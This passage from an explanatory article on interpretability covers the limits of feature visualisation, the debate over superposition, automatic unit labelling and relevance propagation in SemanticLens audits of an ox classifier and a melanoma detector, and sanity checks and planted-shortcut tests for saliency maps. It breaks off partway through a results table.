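A score of 1 means the picture resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble each other, and a score of 0 means it resembles them no more than a photograph of something else would. The score stayed near 0 through the first two-thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. The "cat" picture therefore activates the "cat" unit largely through a different path in the network than photographs of cats do.

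Some of that difference may be harmless, because photographs of one class share backgrounds and lighting that a synthesised image is meant to leave out. But the mismatch extended into layers whose units respond to parts of objects, where the network should respond to a good picture of a cat as it would to a photograph of one. The check can reveal a bad method, but a high score wouldn't prove that a picture is faithful. The randomisation checks that researchers apply to attribution maps have the same limit.

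### What the theorem rules out

Geirhos and colleagues then asked whether a better optimiser could solve the problem. They assumed a perfect one, which finds the images that activate a unit most and least and returns both activations. Their theorems concern what one can infer from this about the unit's response to other images.

A unit that looks at only two pixels, each between 0 and 1, is enough to show the difficulty. Compare these two:

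$$f(x)=0.9x_1+0.1x_2\qquad g(x)=0.1x_1+0.9x_2$$

Both $f$ and $g$ reach their highest value, 1, when both pixels are bright, and their lowest, 0, when both are dark, so their pictures are identical. But when only the first pixel is bright, $f$ gives 0.9 and $g$ gives 0.1. The pictures show whether each weight is positive or negative, but not how large it is.

For any unit, a user can always guess the midpoint between the lowest and highest activation, and will never be wrong by more than half the range. The first theorem states that no method of reading the pictures can guarantee anything better. Whatever the method, and whatever the unit, there is another possible unit with the same pictures for which the largest error is at least

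$$\frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}$$

The second theorem gives a similar result for the much easier question of whether an image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Both theorems hold even if the user knows that the unit belongs to a neural network trained on data. Guarantees become possible only with strong extra knowledge, such as a tight limit on how quickly the activation can change between similar images.

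The theorems describe the worst case, so they don't show that the units of a trained network usually behave this way, and the participants who scored 82% were clearly learning something from the pictures. But the steep drop at the 99th percentile suggests that the difference between a unit's peak response and the rest of its behaviour also matters in practice. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always showing real images beside the synthesised ones. Even that combination can fail, because other researchers have found ways to manipulate a unit's top photographs too. The case for the curve detectors is less affected by these problems, since most of its evidence came from other tests.

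### Units with several meanings

Some of InceptionV1's units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Images synthesised to activate unit 4e:55 showed cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars, and photographs of all three activated it. Olah and colleagues argued in 2020 that the unit was not responding to some subtle property that cats and cars share, because the synthesised images showed whiskers and fur in one case and shiny bodywork in the other.

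Polysemantic units make circuits hard to read. If a unit with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections. Polysemantic units also make shortcuts harder to find, because an inspector can't tell which of a unit's meanings a class relies on.

Olah and colleagues proposed superposition as the explanation. They had found that the car detector in mixed4c, which responded only to cars, fed into several units in the next layer that mainly detected dogs. They took this to mean that the network stored the car feature across units with other uses because it had more features than units.

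In an invented example of superposition, three units each detect a different dog feature and output 1 when it is present. A car activates all three at 0.6. A later unit adds the three values and subtracts 1. One dog feature gives 1 − 1 = 0, while a car gives 1.8 − 1 = 0.8, so the later unit detects cars even though no earlier unit is reserved for them. If two dog features appear together, the result is 2 − 1 = 1, and the later unit activates even when no car is present. Superposition therefore works only if the features that share units rarely occur together. With many units, far more features can share them with little interference.

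*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which is an observation, from superposition, which is one explanation of it. A comment on that post suggests that a unit may instead respond to a single property for which people have no ready concept, so its examples only look unrelated.

Researchers who accepted superposition tried to undo it with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity using a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied this method to the network's early layers. It found curve detectors for orientations missing from the known family and split some polysemantic units into simpler features, as superposition would predict. However, the second network is trained to produce sparse features, so the features it finds are not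 necessarily the ones the original network uses.

### The 2026 dispute over InceptionV1

Nick Cammarata, who had worked on *Zoom In* and is now at the company Goodfire, rejected that paper's account of superposition in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that faults in InceptionV1's architecture muddled the units in its late layers, and that weak inspection tools made them look worse. He presents the essay as informal and its thesis as a working hypothesis.

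Cammarata's main evidence is a retrained version of InceptionV1. Researchers who first studied the network could interpret almost none of the units in its last layer. Cammarata applied changes that designers had since introduced to help deep layers learn, and kept the network's size and training data the same. He reports that 99–100% of the last layer's units became easy to interpret. We would not expect this if superposition had made the units hard to interpret, because the network had no more units than before.

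He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Units in the smallest networks covered broader categories; for example, a small network had one unit for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate units for particular kinds. If a shortage of units forces unrelated features together, the smallest networks should have mixed such features the most, but they did not.

Cammarata also reinterprets the two famous examples. In the car circuit, he found no later unit that reads the combination of dog units to recover the car, as the last step of the invented example does. Without such a unit, the network does not use the hidden car feature, and he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that he now thinks 4e:55 responds to a V shape found in both cats and cars.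 The 2020 article had ruled out this kind of shared property from the pictures. Drawings of plain V shapes would be a good test of the new interpretation, just as drawings of curves helped to establish the curve detectors.

He proposes that units that still seem to have several meanings begin with one during training and then extend to related ones. In a language model, a unit that detected the letters "iy" grew to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished unit might think "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated. He retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture, followed the least legible units, and found that they had extended to related meanings in the same way.

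The human prediction tests do not fit this account easily. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested several networks with newer architectures than InceptionV1, including ResNets, and people found none of them easier to predict. In most networks, including InceptionV1, people's accuracy did not depend much on a unit's depth. The two kinds of evidence measure different things, since one is a judgement that a unit is easy to interpret and the other is how well strangers can predict it. Running the same prediction test on the last layers of the original and the retrained InceptionV1 would show whether the new units are also more predictable. Cammarata has put the retrained network online, so others can at least browse it and check his judgements.

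If he is right, developers could make a network easier to inspect by choosing a better architecture, without a second network to untangle its units. That would make faults easier to find but not less common, because even a fully interpretable unit can support a shortcut.

Other researchers were divided. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the leading models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Most of the argument since then has been about the essay's claims about language models. It estimates that roughly 90% of the units it examined in one model have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical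 companion to the essay, found that a language model's predictions worsened by only 2.9% when they kept just the strongest 8% or so of its neuron activations. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, noted that this figure came from a single model, and tested 23 models. Larger models in the Gemma 3 family needed a smaller share of their neurons for each piece of text, but the largest needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest, so an inspector would have more to examine.

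testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praised the work but pointed out that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether it applies to their unpublished architectures. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron adds to a language model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron responded both to questions about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and to questions about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs look unrelated, but in both cases it contributed the name "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. None of this settles what happens in a CNN, but the method could transfer. For 4e:55, an inspector would trace which later units it feeds and check whether those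 units respond to cats, to cars or to both.

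## Auditing every unit of an object classifier and a skin-cancer classifier

Studying units one at a time, as researchers did with 4e:55, is too slow for a network with thousands of them. SemanticLens automatically labels every unit in a layer and compares the labels with a list of what the network should be using. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) want to check a network part by part, as engineers check an aeroplane. Fraunhofer HHI (2025), the Berlin institute where they developed the method, gives the example of the Airbus A340-600, which has more than four million parts, and engineers must understand and document what each one does.

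A unit acquires its role during training, so the auditor has to infer that role from examples instead of checking the unit against an existing specification, as one could with an aircraft part. Dreyer and colleagues tried this on an ImageNet classifier and on a network that detects melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Both networks had units that responded to things that should not affect the answer.

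### Labelling units automatically

Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, was the first method to label individual units automatically. It uses Broden, a collection of images in which people have marked the pixels that belong to each concept, such as "dog" or "striped". Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, describe how it works. For each unit $k$, the method enlarges the feature maps to the size of the images and keeps only the strongest 0.5% of activations across the collection. These positions form a mask $M_k(x)$ on each image $x$. The method then measures how well the mask overlaps with the region $L_c(x)$ marked as concept $c$:

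$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

The unit counts as a detector of $c$ if this score is above 0.04, which is a low threshold. If the mask and the marked region each cover 1,000 pixels and share only 80, the score is 80/1,920, or about 0.042, and the unit still counts as a detector. Marking pixels is also expensive, and the method can't find a concept that nobody marked.

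CLIP-Dissect does without the marked pixels. It relies on CLIP, a pair of networks that learned from images and their captions. One network turns an image into a vector, the other turns a text into a vector, and training brought the vectors of matching pairs close together. The method has three steps:

1. For every image $i$ in a large collection and every candidate concept $j$, compute how well they match, $P_{ij}=I_i\cdot T_j$, where $I_i$ and $T_j$ are CLIP's vectors.
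2. Run the same images through the network under inspection and record each unit's average activation for each image.
3. Give each unit the concept whose matches best fit its activations.

The rule for "best fit" matters a great deal. Oikarinen and Weng tested several on the last layer of a ResNet-50, where the right label is known because each unit stands for one class. When they offered the 1,000 class names as candidates, plain cosine similarity found the right one for 15.9% of the units and their best rule for 95%. The better rule looks at the images $B_k$ that activate the unit most, and penalises concepts that would fit many other units too:

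$$\log p(c\mid B_k)-\lambda\log p(c)$$

In an invented example with a single top image and $\lambda=1$, CLIP gives "animal" a probability of 0.5 and "zebra" 0.3, but across all units "animal" averages 0.25 and "zebra" 0.01. The scores are then $\log(0.5/0.25)\approx0.7$ and $\log(0.3/0.01)\approx3.4$, so the unit gets the more specific label, "zebra".

The 95% was measured on units with an exact answer on the list. Oikarinen and Weng judged the description a good match for 65.5% of 500 randomly chosen units. The method labelled five layers of a ResNet-50 in under four minutes, while Network Dissection needed more than four hours.

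Both methods describe what activates a unit. Neither of them shows whether the network's answer depends on it.

### Tracing a score back through chosen units

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) measures this dependence. It starts with the score of one class and shares it out among the units of the layer below, in proportion to what each of them contributed. If unit $i$ has activation $a_i$ and is connected to unit $j$ by the weight $w_{ij}$, its contribution is $z_{ij}=a_iw_{ij}$. Let $z_j$ be the sum of all contributions to $j$, and $R_j$ the relevance that $j$ has received from above. Unit $i$ then gets

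$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}R_j,\qquad R_i=\sum_j R_{i\leftarrow j}$$

A unit with a relevance of 6 and two inputs that contributed 2 and 1 passes 4 to the first and 2 to the second. The total stays at 6 through every layer, and the relevance scores of the pixels form a heat map. Inputs can also count against the class: contributions of 4 and −1 would receive 8 and −2, which still add up to 6. When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, their sum $z_j$ is close to zero and the shares become very large. *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (2016) describes the usual remedy, which is to add a small term that keeps the denominator away from zero.

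An LRP map combines everything the network used, so like other attribution maps it does not show which property of the highlighted parts mattered. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, split the map up by unit. Concept relevance propagation (CRP) makes the same backward pass, but at a chosen layer it lets relevance through only at a chosen set of units $\theta$:

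$$R_{i\leftarrow j}(x\mid\theta)=\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,\delta_j\,R_j(x),\qquad \delta_j=\begin{cases}1&\text{if } j\in\theta\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In the example above, keeping only the unit with a relevance of 4 gives a heat map whose values add up to 4. The map shows which parts of the image led to that unit's contribution, which is two-thirds of the score.

A filter can be active on an image but have negative relevance, which means it counts against the class in question. Achtibat and colleagues found a group of filters in a VGG-16 that all responded to buttons and keys. On a photograph of a remote control, a filter for keyboard layouts was active but counted against "remote control", while two filters for round buttons counted in favour. For a laptop, the signs of their relevance were roughly reversed. Someone who had seen only the activations might have concluded that these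 filters were duplicates.

The team also tested whether CRP helps people recognise a shortcut. They trained two classifiers, one of which relied on a thick black border around the image, and asked participants whether the border had influenced a prediction. With CRP, participants answered correctly in 89.1% of cases where the border had influenced the prediction and 72.6% of cases where it had not. With Grad-CAM, the figures were 74.9% and 52.6%, the second hardly better than guessing. The participants knew which fault to look for, so the experiment does not show whether they would have noticed a fault they were not looking for.

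### From top images to an audit

SemanticLens combines automatic labels with CRP. An audit has five steps:

1. For each unit $k$, find the images that activate it most. Dreyer and colleagues used 30 for ImageNet and 20 for the smaller set of skin images.
2. Compute the unit's CRP heat map on each of these images, and crop away the surroundings where the map is below 1% of its maximum. The crops form the set $E_k$.
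3. Feed the crops to a vision-language model $\mathcal F$, such as CLIP, and average the resulting vectors:

$$\vartheta_k=\frac{1}{|E_k|}\sum_{x\in E_k}\mathcal F(x)$$

4. Write one list of valid concepts and one of unwanted concepts, and turn each entry into a vector $v$ with the same model. Score the unit against each list by its best match, less its similarity to an empty prompt $v_0$, such as "an image of" with no object named:

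$$a_k=\max_{v}\big[s(v,\vartheta_k)-s(v_0,\vartheta_k)\big],\qquad s(v,\vartheta)=\frac{v\cdot\vartheta}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert\vartheta\rVert}$$

5. Use CRP to compute how relevant the unit is to the class on test images, and concentrate on the units with high relevance.

Suppose a unit's average vector has a similarity of 0.28 to "palm tree", its best match on the list of unwanted concepts, and 0.18 to "curved horns", its best match on the list of valid ones. Subtracting its similarity to the empty prompt, 0.20, gives scores of 0.08 for unwanted concepts and −0.02 for valid ones. If the unit also supplies a third of the relevance for "ox" in some images, the network has probably learned a shortcut. If its relevance to "ox" is close to zero, the unit may serve another class. When a unit scores above zero on neither list, a person needs to look at its images.

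Step 2 crops the photographs because much of a whole photograph has nothing to do with the unit. A unit for noses and a unit for eyes would have nearly the same top photographs, all of them faces, but different crops.

### Palm trees, carts and oxen

The first audit examined ResNet50v2, a ResNet-50 trained for longer. Its last feature layer has 2,048 units. For the class "ox", the valid concepts included curved horns, a wide muzzle and a large muscular body. Several units relevant to the class matched these concepts, but others responded to carts, palm trees and Indian people. ImageNet photographs of oxen often show farmers ploughing, so all three features help predict the label.

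The team found some of these by looking at images rather than by comparing units with a list. When they first labelled the units, some that were relevant to "ox" matched no label better than the empty prompt. People then looked at the top images for these units and recognised Indian people, palm trees and watermarks. The text audit could use these concepts once they were on the list. The method therefore relied on some human input here, although the institute's announcement says it works without human intervention. Fraunhofer HHI's project page, *SemanticLens*, more cautiously describes the human input as minimal.

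CRP also showed where else the network used these units. The unit for Indian people was highly relevant to the classes "butcher shop", "scale" and "rickshaw", and a separate unit for people with dark skin contributed to "steel drum". Using such units to identify objects could lead to unequal treatment, although a unit that recognises a group of people is not a fault in itself.

To find out whether the unwanted features affect the network's answer, Dreyer and colleagues used an image generator, Stable Diffusion, to make pictures that had these features but were meant to contain no ox. They compared the "ox" scores of these pictures with those of real ox photographs. When the pictures had only one of the features, the AUC was above 0.98, so the network almost always gave the real ox the higher score. When they combined several features, showing an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees,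 the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five answers for more than half of the pictures. Testing one suspected shortcut at a time would therefore have given reassuring results. The result depends on the pictures containing no ox, but an image generator can learn the same link between carts and oxen as a classifier, so it may have added oxen to some of them.

A comparison of ResNet50v2 with VGG-16 gives better evidence that the labels are meaningful, because the audit correctly indicated which network would be more sensitive to palm trees. In VGG-16, the audit found units for carts and savannah but none for palm trees. When the team replaced the savannah in the generated pictures with palm trees, ResNet50v2 responded much more strongly than VGG-16.

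Dreyer and colleagues then checked ResNet50v2 on 26 more ImageNet classes. Every class had at least one relevant unit that did not match a valid concept. For example, the network used snow as evidence for "shovel" and children as evidence for "screwdriver".

How alarming this is depends on which concepts are listed as valid for each class. The list for "red fox" includes "running through snow", so snow counts as valid evidence for a fox but as a shortcut for a shovel. Both choices are defensible, since a photograph's setting is often informative, but they are human judgements that the method can't make. A mismatch also doesn't show how much harm a unit does. The team tested this for "ox" using generated pictures, but without a similar test, the results for the other classes are only lists of suspect units.

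### A melanoma detector that used plasters and red skin

For the second audit, Dreyer and colleagues trained a VGG-16 on 25,331 close-up photographs of skin from a public collection to separate melanoma from everything else, which they called "other". Dermatologists look for melanoma with the ABCDE rule: asymmetry, an irregular border, uneven colour, a large diameter, and evolution over time. The team turned this rule into valid concepts, such as "ragged border" and "blue-white veil". Their unwanted concepts included rulers, hairs, plasters, ink marks and reddened skin. To compare the units with these lists, they used a version of CLIP trained on images of skin lesions.

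The network had learned several of the proper diagnostic signs, including the blue-white veil and irregular streaks. It also had units that detected red skin, blue plasters and measuring scales, and CRP showed that it used them in its classifications. Red skin and plasters counted strongly towards "other", and measuring scales counted slightly more towards "melanoma".

The plaster shortcut is dangerous because it could lead the network to classify a melanoma with a plaster beside it as harmless. Ordinary testing would not have revealed this because the test set contained no melanomas with plasters or reddened skin. Treating either as a sign of a harmless spot would therefore not have caused any errors on the test set.

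The team had also trained this network with an extra penalty on the activity of its units, which generally made units more specific in their other experiments. An audit of a VGG-16 trained in the usual way might have produced less clear results.

### Removing the units or retraining the network

Dreyer and colleagues tried two repairs. In the first, they pruned the network without further training, permanently switching off 40 of the 512 units in its last feature layer, all labelled with unwanted concepts. In the second, they retrained the network on altered data. They used the labelled units to find and remove training photographs with rulers, plasters or red skin, then added artificial versions of these features to other training images at random.

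Both repairs improved accuracy on clean test images, which had none of the unwanted features. For melanoma, accuracy rose from 71.4% to 72.8%, though the team does not say which repair gave that figure. This gain is small, amounting to fewer than 35 images, because the full test set has 2,533 images and most of them do not show melanoma.

The two repairs differed much more on images with the unwanted features added. Some of these were clean photographs with rulers or plasters pasted in from other real photographs. Others had a red tint, made by mixing 70% of the original colour with 30% of a pinkish red. Retraining greatly reduced the effect of all three features. The pruned network was only slightly less sensitive than the original, and the red tint still lowered its accuracy on non-melanoma images by more than 20%.

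Pruning may have done so little because information about a feature is rarely confined to the units labelled with it. Suppose a red tint adds 1.0 to a class's score through one unit labelled "red skin", and 0.1 through each of 30 other units that respond mainly to something else. The total effect is 4.0, so removing the labelled unit leaves 3.0. Retraining doesn't require finding these units. If plasters appear at random on both melanomas and harmless spots in the training images, they no longer predict the diagnosis, and training weakens every connection that relied on them.

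The red-tint test probably measured a different sensitivity from the one the audit found. In the audit, red skin counted towards "other", so a tint acting through the same shortcut should have made the network more likely to answer "other" and raised its accuracy on non-melanoma images. Instead, the tint pushed many of those images towards "melanoma". It covered the mole as well as the skin around it, and colour within a mole is a legitimate sign of melanoma. The pasted rulers and plasters are closer to the original shortcuts.

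Pruning can also do damage. Achtibat and colleagues found filters in an ImageNet network that detected thin white strokes and helped it recognise the class "safe" from a watermark on the photographs. Switching off the 20 filters most relevant to the watermark lowered the network's confidence in one such image but did not change its classification, so the network was also using other features. One of these filters also detected watermarks in "whistle", "mop", "can opener" and several other classes, which nobody had suspected. But the same filter responded to a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, where white strokes are valid evidence. Removing it for every class could make the network worse at recognising pumas, so Achtibat and colleagues suggest correcting only the affected classes.

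SpuFix, an earlier method, also relies on pruning. According to Dreyer and colleagues, its designers labelled the unwanted features of one ResNet-50 by hand, then looked for directions in other networks that were active on the same images and removed them, so they did not have to label each network again. The designers also collected photographs that show only the unwanted features of 100 ImageNet classes. Developers can use these photographs to test whether a repaired network still gives the wrong answer, without the uncertainty of generated pictures.

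Retraining takes more computing time than pruning, and the developers have to know which features to add to the training images. Dreyer and colleagues tested the retrained network on the same three kinds of feature that they had trained it to ignore, so the test does not cover shortcuts that the audit missed. The network had learned more than a few fixed patterns, though, because the pasted test features came from real photographs and the training ones were made by hand. Retraining also gives every unit new weights, so the old labels no longer apply and the new network needs its own audit.

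### How far the labels can be trusted

An audit is only as good as its labels, and Dreyer and colleagues tested theirs on ImageNet networks. For each possible label $t$, they generated 40 pictures with Stable Diffusion and measured the unit's average response $A_k(t)$. They then scored the chosen label $c$ by where its response fell between the weakest and the strongest:

$$\phi=\frac{A_k(c)-\min_t A_k(t)}{\max_t A_k(t)-\min_t A_k(t)}$$

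If the best label's pictures give a response of 5, the worst label's pictures a response of 1 and the chosen label's pictures a response of 3, the score is 0.5. The table shows averages over 200 units in the last feature layer. One label set is the ImageNet class names, and the other comes from Broden, which also covers parts, colours and textures.

| Network and labels | Random labels | CLIP-Dissect | SemanticLens |
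|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50v2, ImageNet classes | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| ResNet50v2, Broden | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet classes | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| VGG-16, Broden | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.39 |

The labels are far better than chance but often not the best available, and SemanticLens did worse than the older CLIP-Dissect on VGG-16, the architecture the melanoma detector also uses. The team could not check the detector's labels with generated pictures in the same way, because Stable Diffusion is not available for skin lesions. The evidence for those labels is the top images and the tests with pasted rulers and plasters.

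The vision-language model can also introduce errors. It may represent a specialised field poorly, or it may have learned the same unwanted associations as the network being audited. If it associates carts with oxen, it could place a unit that detects carts close to "ox" and make a shortcut look legitimate. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that such biases would affect the audit and recommend choosing a model that suits the field, as they did for the skin-cancer classifier.

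Averaging makes a polysemantic unit match each of its meanings less well than a specialised unit would. If half of the unit's crops give the vector (1, 0) and the other half (0, 1), the average is (0.5, 0.5), whose similarity to each is only 0.71. Both meanings may then score lower than the empty prompt. Dreyer and colleagues can detect some of these units by dividing the crops into two groups and comparing the groups' averages. They found many in the standard VGG-16, where a larger share of the relevant units matched neither list.

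The crops also come only from a unit's strongest responses, which Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had found to be a poor guide to slightly weaker ones. Among the skin images, the 20th strongest activation was on average more than 40% of the strongest, so the crops cover a fair range. But a weak response to something else could still matter if it occurs in thousands of images. Achtibat and colleagues had argued for choosing examples by relevance because the images that activate a unit most are not always those in which the network uses it. SemanticLens chooses examples by activation and computes relevance separately.

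"Every unit" in these audits means every unit of the last feature layer. The method also works on earlier layers, but the labels are much weaker there. In the first block of ResNet50v2, SemanticLens scored 0.53 with Broden labels, compared with 0.51 for random labels, perhaps because the label lists contain few concepts that suit such simple units. Some faults, such as the traffic-light detector's blind band, don't belong to any particular unit, and someone auditing units for unwanted concepts would have had no reason to flag that band.

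## What inspectors find when faults are planted in a network

The audit of the melanoma detector found units that respond to plasters, measuring scales and red skin, but nobody knows how many other shortcuts it missed. Experimenters who plant a fault know what there is to find, so they can count how often people or tools find it. They can also test a method on a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so a method that appears to explain what it learned must be wrong.

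### Scrambling the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) computed attribution maps for a trained network, then replaced its weights with random values, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the maps after each layer. A map that barely changes cannot depend much on what the network learned, so it is no use for debugging.

In a second check, the team shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of the training images. It could do this only by memorising the labels, and on new images it did no better than guessing. If a map of a CT scan looks the same whether the network learned real diagnoses or shuffled ones, it can't be used to explain the link between scan and diagnosis.

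Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed these checks. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, and their maps barely changed even when every weight was random. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced very similar pictures. Guided Grad-CAM takes its fine detail from guided backpropagation, and it was the combined map with which Selvaraju and colleagues' online workers had done best.

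Some methods multiply the gradient by the input, and their maps can deceive the eye. Suppose a row of four pixels from a handwritten digit has the values 0, 1, 1, 0. A trained network gives the gradients 0.3, 0.8, −0.2 and 0.5, and a random one gives −0.6, −0.4, 0.7 and 0.1. The products are

$$(0,\;0.8,\;-0.2,\;0)\qquad\text{and}\qquad(0,\;-0.4,\;0.7,\;0)$$

Both maps highlight the two middle pixels, because the background is zero whatever the weights are. Only the signs show that the networks differ. Adebayo and colleagues found this pattern in Inception v3, a later relative of InceptionV1. A bird's outline remained visible in the maps after they scrambled several blocks of layers, but when they took the signs into account, the correlation between the old and new maps fell to zero almost at once. Integrated gradients, a popular method that adds up gradients between a blank image and the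 real one before multiplying, behaved the same way.

Passing the check shows only that a map depends on the network's weights in some way. A method may fail partly because of the images chosen, since almost any map falls on the object when a picture shows a single object on a plain background. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the check on pictures that contain several objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the relevant object for the trained network and gave a visibly different map for a network with random weights.

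### False findings from random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found regions of its brain that responded to the people's emotions. The analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 comparisons produce about 50 positive results by chance.

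*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with BERT, a language model, after setting its weights at random. The analysis used the model's activations on 300 sentences from film reviews and found components that correlated with whether a review was positive. Correcting for the number of comparisons should remove these correlations. A simple classifier trained on the activations also did better than chance. This result is harder to dismiss because even a random network passes on some information about its input.

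The paper's remedy is to run the same analysis on randomised copies of the network and require the trained one to do better. If the trained network beats all $B$ copies, the smallest possible $p$-value, the probability of such a result by chance, is

$$p=\frac{1}{B+1}$$

Twenty copies are therefore enough to get below 0.05, and the inspector doesn't have to retrain anything. An inspector who finds a "ruler" unit among 512 units could check how well the best of 512 random units matches "ruler".

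Random copies do not solve the deeper problem that several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well. If two groups of units can each produce an answer alone, switching off either one leaves the answer unchanged, and an inspector may wrongly conclude that neither matters. The pruned melanoma detector may be an example.

### Where a heat map belongs on the image

Grad-CAM passes the randomisation checks, but its maps can still mark the wrong place. The method computes a small grid and stretches it over the image, which assumes that each cell reflects the pixels beneath it. In *FAME*, Zhang and Günther (2026) tested this assumption on the 7×7 final feature maps of several deep networks. For each cell, they altered the image in small steps to push the cell's activations towards zero, and recorded which pixels changed most.

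In a photograph of a bear, some cells of a ResNet-101 depended on the part beneath them, such as an ear, while others depended on much of the body and the background. In face-recognition networks, the cells of the shallowest network depended on areas close to their own, but cells along the top edge of the deeper ones depended on the middle of the face. An inspector who took a heat map literally could therefore attribute to the forehead something the network had detected in the nose. The published pictures show that this can happen, but they cover too few images to show how often.

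Zhang and Günther also applied their method to class scores, which gives a map at the resolution of the image. They compared it with other methods on 5,000 ImageNet photographs:

| Method | Overlap with the object's box | Damage after removing the top 10% of pixels | Damage after removing the top 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 38.8% | 0.27 | 2.26 |
| FullGradCAM, which combines several layers | 48.8% | 0.25 | 2.29 |
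| FAME | 46.1% | 0.43 | 2.17 |

The best method depends on the column. The overlap score is a poor guide for finding shortcuts because it rewards maps that cover the object. If a network recognises oxen by their carts, an accurate map should highlight the cart and would get a low score.

The other two columns measure faithfulness, meaning how far the network's answer really depends on the pixels that the map ranks highest. A deletion test removes those pixels first and looks for a fast drop in the score. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores them first. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, define the insertion score for an image $x$ with $d$ pixels as

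$$A=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\delta(x,x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the image with only its $i$ highest-ranked pixels restored, and $\delta$ measures how close the network's output is to its output for the full image. If an image has four regions and restoring them in the map's order gives $\delta$ values of 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, the score is 0.825. If the map ranks the important region last, the values might be 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0, and the score falls to 0.425.

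Møller and colleagues trained a second network to produce maps that maximise the insertion score directly. They report that its maps also do well on other measures and pass the weight-randomisation check. These other results matter because a high insertion score is not independent evidence for a method designed to achieve one. Results also depend on how the tests hide pixels. Black squares add sharp edges that the network may wrongly treat as features, and blurring may leave enough information for it to recognise the object.

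A faithful map still has to help a person notice a fault, and none of these scores measures that.

### Three planted shortcuts

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) consider an engineer who receives a trained network that reads knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag. They ask whether post-hoc explanation methods can reveal this reliance.

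To find out, the team trained small CNNs and ResNet-50s on three tasks: estimating a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and naming one of ten dog breeds. They added a shortcut to the training images of a single class, such as "pre-puberty". It was either a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. They then checked that the network had learned it. For a shortcut linked to class $j$, the test is

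$$P\big[\text{answer with the shortcut added}=j\;\big|\;\text{answer without it}\neq j\big]$$

If adding the tag changed 90 of 100 other answers to "pre-puberty", the score would be 0.9. The team required a faulty network to score above 0.85 and a normal one to score below 0.1 for every class and all three shortcuts.

They compared maps using SSIM, a measure of visual similarity. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. Three comparisons correspond to three situations an inspector might face:

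- The known-signal measure compares the faulty network's map of an image that contains the shortcut with an ideal map that highlights only the shortcut. A high value means that an inspector with the right image would see the fault.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares the faulty and normal networks' maps of the same clean image. A high value means that an inspector who has no images with the shortcut would see nothing unusual.
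- The false-alarm measure compares the two networks' maps of an image that contains the shortcut. A high value means that the map may accuse a network that ignores it.

A variant of the false-alarm measure compares the normal network's map with the ideal one. The table below shows the results for hand X-rays. SmoothGrad, in the second column, averages the gradients over 50 noisy copies of the image.

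| Shortcut and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag, normal network against ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur, known signal | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
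| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

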